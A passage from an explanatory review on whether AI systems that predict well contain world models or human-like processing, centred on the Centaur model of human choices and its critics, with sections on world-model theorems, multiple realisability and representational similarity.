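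The two papers also use "world model" differently. The orbit network predicts what comes next on familiar orbits, which is close to what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to use masses, positions and velocities when it learns something new. Even an agent that satisfied the theorem in a simulated solar system might calculate its predictions from ellipses or forces, or look them up in a table.

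### Partial models

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the theorem's assumption of uniform success. They proved that no fixed failure rate below 100% can hold for goals of every depth if an agent is suboptimal and bases its choices only on the goal and the current state. The theorem still applies at any depth where the agent succeeds, and their proof doesn't cover agents that remember earlier states. But the proof makes unlimited precision unrealistic for suboptimal agents without such memory.

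Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its choices give a good estimate of that transition's probability, even if it does badly on other goals. At a depth of 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67% in one example, compared with 5.31% under the original theorem. They also tested the method in a maze with 625 positions. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at transitions that had passed the check, but it often went round in circles when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed.

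To decide whether a transition passes the check, someone must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues proved that this outside information matters, because if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can invent a false model of the environment in which the same choices would count as good. A model that makes sense of an agent's behaviour may therefore still be inaccurate.

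*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav obtain a similar result for agents that can repeatedly start again, but they recover a model of the agent's observations, and it may be impossible to recover the hidden states. For example, if every state looks the same to an agent, the best choices don't depend on the transition probabilities, so even perfect behaviour can't reveal them.

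## Centaur: does predicting human choices show human-like processing?

A network that predicts people's choices might work like a person, since people also take in information and turn it into an answer. By contrast, nobody supposes that a network that predicts a planet's orbit works like the planet. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a language model that is the best-known attempt to build a network that predicts people's choices.

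### Ten million choices

The researchers rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text to create Psych-101, which covers 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each text gives the instructions and then lists what one participant saw and did. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the Llama model that adds two-digit numbers, to predict only the participants' choices. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

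One of the games, the *two-step task*, comes up repeatedly in the debate about Centaur. A player chooses one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of flights it goes to the other one. The player then chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. If a player finds treasure after an unusual flight, a *model-free* strategy repeats what worked and takes the same spaceship again, while a *model-based* strategy considers where each spaceship usually goes and switches to the other one, because it is more likely to reach that planet. People's choices show signs of both strategies.

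Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
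|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story: flying carpets, not spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure: three options, not two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject: logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The specialised models were at a disadvantage because the researchers used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person.

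The researchers also used brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. They fitted a linear map from the model's hidden states to the activity in each brain region, then tested it on scans they had not used for fitting. Centaur's hidden states predicted the activity better than the original Llama's did, with a correlation of about 0.37 at best. In scans of five people reading sentences, the benefit of fine-tuning was barely significant overall and not significant in any single layer.

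### What the researchers claim

Binz and colleagues call Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition" and say that it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They don't say that it makes choices by the same steps as people. They suggest using its hidden states to form hypotheses about how people process information, and testing these in further experiments. They want researchers to develop the model into a single theory of how the mind works, which implies that it isn't one yet.

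Other versions of the claim were stronger than the published paper's. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. Helmholtz Munich, the lead researchers' institute, titled its announcement *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

Marcel Binz came closer to an argument from success when he discussed one result with The New York Times (2025). In economic games, Centaur predicted human players' moves with 64% accuracy and artificial players' moves with only 35%, and people had also found the artificial players harder to predict. Binz took this to mean that Centaur had picked up on things that matter in human cognition. Centaur has certainly learned regularities in how people play, but a network trained on ten million human choices could learn those in many ways.

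Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, so we would expect it to predict them well whether or not it takes the same steps as a person. Its accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that it takes those steps. Success on new tasks is more informative, because it counts against mechanisms that work only on the tasks Centaur was trained on.

### Predicting a player and playing the game

In the tests in the table, Centaur could see what the participant had already done. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this can make a poor model of behaviour look good. For example, if someone plays the left-hand slot machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the right-hand one for the next 45, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly. But a simulated player that followed this rule would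 stay on the first machine for the whole game.

Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play the games itself. In one game, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur had predicted the choices of another player, a simple learning program, better than the original Llama had. But it adapted less clearly when it played by itself, and in some runs it never switched machines. Because the other player was not a person, the result is more direct evidence of poor adaptation than of a difference from people.

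They used human data for a second game, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to benefit from what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this game and found its exploration and winnings similar to people's, so the two studies conflict. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur stuck to outdated rules more often than people do.

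### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.
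- They removed everything except the participant's earlier choices.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of the tasks when it was given only the earlier choices. It always predicted choices significantly better with the full text. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

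The order to answer "J" is the least convincing of these tests. In the rest of the text, the participant did not press J every time, and Centaur was trained to predict the participant. Someone who understood the order but was also trying to predict the participant might have ignored it too. Removing the instructions isn't decisive either, since a reader can often work out a game's rules from the record of play.

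The third test is stronger evidence. A list of earlier choices omits what the options were and which ones were rewarded, so a model that uses only the list can't weigh the options as a participant would. It can still learn that people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. Centaur may do more than this when it has the full text, but it doesn't need to in order to score well on two tasks.

In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the study covered only four tasks and so had not refuted the wider research programme, but that it had shifted the burden of proof. Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions by publication.

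### Where people reach a limit

Another way to distinguish Centaur from a person is to give it a task that people fail. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues asked it to recall digits. According to a report in *Science* quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Bowers's team could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond.

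Centaur's recall of digits is better evidence about its processing than its reaction times are. A person has to hold the digits in memory, while Centaur still has access to them in its input. Both may do well on a short list, but their performance differs on a long one. Centaur's reaction times are numbers in its output, not measurements of how long it took to respond, so an absurd one mainly shows that Centaur can predict badly.

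In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, and that even a model with human-like limits might not explain anything. Orr and colleagues make a related point about theories. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but fine-tuning on data with that pattern could teach a language model to predict it. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

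The flexibility of the training method is a good objection to treating that method as a theory of the mind. But the trained Centaur has one particular set of weights and therefore some particular mechanism, even if nobody has described it. The method's flexibility doesn't show that this mechanism differs from a person's.

Orr and colleagues also note that participants often saw pictures or had to respond at a certain speed, while Centaur read a text description. Nobody had given people the text versions for comparison. The transcription is an interpretation map, and a poor transcription could make two different tasks look the same.

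### Can an ordinary language model do the same?

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to match Centaur's results with systems not trained on Psych-101. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether human-like performance supports claims about human-like processing. They gave five general-purpose language models a file about the two-step task and measured how well the models' answers matched people's choices.

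| System | Typical probability of the human choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 60% |
| General models with the file | 56–58% |
| Specialised psychological model | 54% |
| Two general models without the current round's rewards | 50–51% |

The last row shows a serious problem with the comparison. The file listed which aliens would hand over treasure in each round, which the human players couldn't know. When this information was removed, the two models that were retested did little better than guessing. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model. So the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary language model can match Centaur under the same conditions.

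A system that could look up the rewards came close to Centaur's score and did better than the specialised model, although people playing the game could not have used that method. This gives some support to the general argument that a good score is weak evidence of human-like processing.

Their comparison with brain scans has a similar weakness. They prompted the language models to give the activity in 14 brain regions for every choice, and the best model's answers correlated with the human scans at 0.93 on average. But the instructions included an example of a typical pattern, so a model could score well by repeating something like it each time, without predicting how activity changed from one choice to the next. This score and Centaur's 0.37 also measure different things.

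Centaur scored 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility under the framework, with high marks for matching behaviour and low marks for its mechanism. Four requirements came from theories of how people play the two-step task, and Centaur met only the one for keeping information available between choices. Da Pelo and colleagues said it lacked human memory limits, did not update its weights while playing, and had no explicit mechanism for model-based planning.

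The first two judgements follow from Centaur's design, but the third needs more evidence. Da Pelo and colleagues inferred it from Centaur's use of a single pass through its layers to produce each answer. A pass through many layers could still combine each spaceship's likely destination with the value of going there. To test this, researchers would have to look for those quantities in the hidden states and change them.

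### A source of hypotheses

Many of these objections matter less if researchers use Centaur only as a tool. Binz agreed in The New York Times that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, and hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. Namazova and colleagues criticize Centaur but accept that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

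Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a simple model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the simple model did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A model that blended the two rules fitted the data about as well as Centaur did. Psychologists can test this blended rule without assuming anything about how Centaur works.

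In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated a similar search. Several of them had helped build Centaur. Language models proposed theories and designed experiments to distinguish them, and Centaur replaced the human participants. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people.

According to the better theory, people compare products one feature at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stop if the products differ enough on one. Otherwise, they add up all the features. The theory's predictions of how many people would choose each product were off by roughly 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two standard theories the search started from. Theories from a search that used human participants did slightly better, at about 13 points, but that search had used these same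 ten experiments.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur can succeed here despite its faults because a simulator used to search for theories has to respond like people only in the respects that distinguish the competing theories. They acknowledge that its errors could still have led to a theory that described Centaur rather than people, which is why they needed the human data. The new task was also close to one in Centaur's training data, and it had no feedback or links between rounds, which could have caused problems. Repeating the search with the original Llama instead of Centaur would help show how much the training on human choices contributed.

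### Does psychology need a shared mechanism?

Centaur and a person could make the same choices by different mechanisms. This possibility, called multiple realisability, seems to weaken the case that Centaur's success at predicting human choices shows human-like processing.

But philosophers have also used multiple realisability to argue that such differences don't matter. They reasoned that if minds can run on different materials, psychologists can study the mind as programmers study software, without worrying about the hardware. On this view, the same psychological account could be true of people and Centaur, even though people have neurons and Centaur has transformer layers.

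How much this supports calling Centaur's processing human-like depends on what the psychological account includes. Functionalists care about how inner states affect one another, not just about behaviour. A model-based player of the two-step task needs an inner state, whether in neurons or silicon, that records where each spaceship usually goes and influences which one the player chooses. If Centaur has no such state and predicts the same choices from players' habits, it differs from a model-based player even at the level of psychology.

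So multiple realisability answers the objection that Centaur isn't made like a brain, but not the objection that it may not take the same steps. Matching people's choices is enough only if we just want to describe or forecast them. It may be enough for a researcher estimating how many participants an experiment needs, but not for someone who wants to know why people switch spaceships.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, accept that multiple realisability means we can't identify a psychological state with any one kind of physical state. But they say it does not follow that psychologists can ignore the physical details when investigating the mind.

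Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. No physical property makes something a pawn, and a player who knows the rules doesn't need to think about what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same shape. Psychologists are in a similar position to that observer, because they don't yet know the rules of the mind.

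McGrath and Russin use this point against a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neural networks could at best be "mere" implementations of the symbolic processes psychologists already described, so psychologists could learn little from them. McGrath and Russin reply that existing theories are usually too vague for a network to merely implement them. If a network plans, we can ask what kind of planning it does and how it learned to do so, and the answers may suggest a better theory of human planning.

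This is a reason to study Centaur's internals, but it doesn't show that the processing there is human-like. McGrath and Russin themselves say it would take more detailed work to show that a particular network shares a human capacity.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, count Centaur's wide range of tasks in its favour, because success on many tasks is harder to explain by coincidence than success on one. But they think a human-like pattern in a single model shows at most that such a pattern is possible. They recommend comparing models that differ in design or training, or removing parts of a model, to find out which features are necessary for the pattern.

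### Same representations, different functions

The brain scans concern what happens inside Centaur and inside people, but similar representations aren't enough to show human-like processing. Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe showed why in 2025 by studying networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden state W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x.

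We can see the problem in three tiny networks with two inputs:

| Network | Hidden state | Output | Distance between the hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | 1.41 |
| B | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | x₁ + x₂ | 0 |
| C | (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | 1.41 |

A and B always give the same output, but B has the same hidden state for two inputs that A keeps apart. A and C have identical hidden states but compute different functions, because they use those states differently. More generally, we can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix G and W₂ by its inverse, which changes the hidden states but not the output:

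(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁.

Anderson used the same cancellation to show that a picture and a description could produce the same responses.

Braun and colleagues found that this freedom remains even when a network performs well on new inputs or tolerates noise in its inputs, but robustness to noise in the *weights* restricts it. In A, for example, noise in the output weights affects the answer through two hidden values instead of one. Networks that have to tolerate such noise must use representations suited to the task. Two systems might therefore have similar representations because both need this kind of robustness, not simply because they compute the same function.

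These results show that similarity alone can't establish that Centaur and the brain share a function, still less a mechanism, though they don't show that the similarity is misleading. Binz and colleagues also used a fairly permissive measure of similarity, a linear map from Centaur's hidden states to brain activity. Such a map can pick out any information in the hidden states that helps to predict brain activity, such as whether the player has just found treasure, even if Centaur never uses that information to choose.

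The measure also favours models with a lot of information in their hidden states. Binz and colleagues found that a conventional psychological model, whose few variables carry much less information, predicted brain activity far less well. That would probably happen even if people used exactly that model's algorithm. The comparison with the original Llama is fairer, because its hidden states are the same size as Centaur's. It suggests that training on human choices made information related to brain activity easier to read out, but it doesn't show what Centaur does with that information.

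Interchange interventions could help answer that question. Researchers could look for a part of Centaur's hidden state that records whether the last flight was unusual, replace it with the corresponding part from a usual flight, and check whether Centaur changes its choice of spaceship as a model-based player would. If it did, that would be evidence of one step in Centaur's processing. Researchers would still need separate evidence that people take the same step, such as how people's choices change when something disrupts their memory of the flight.
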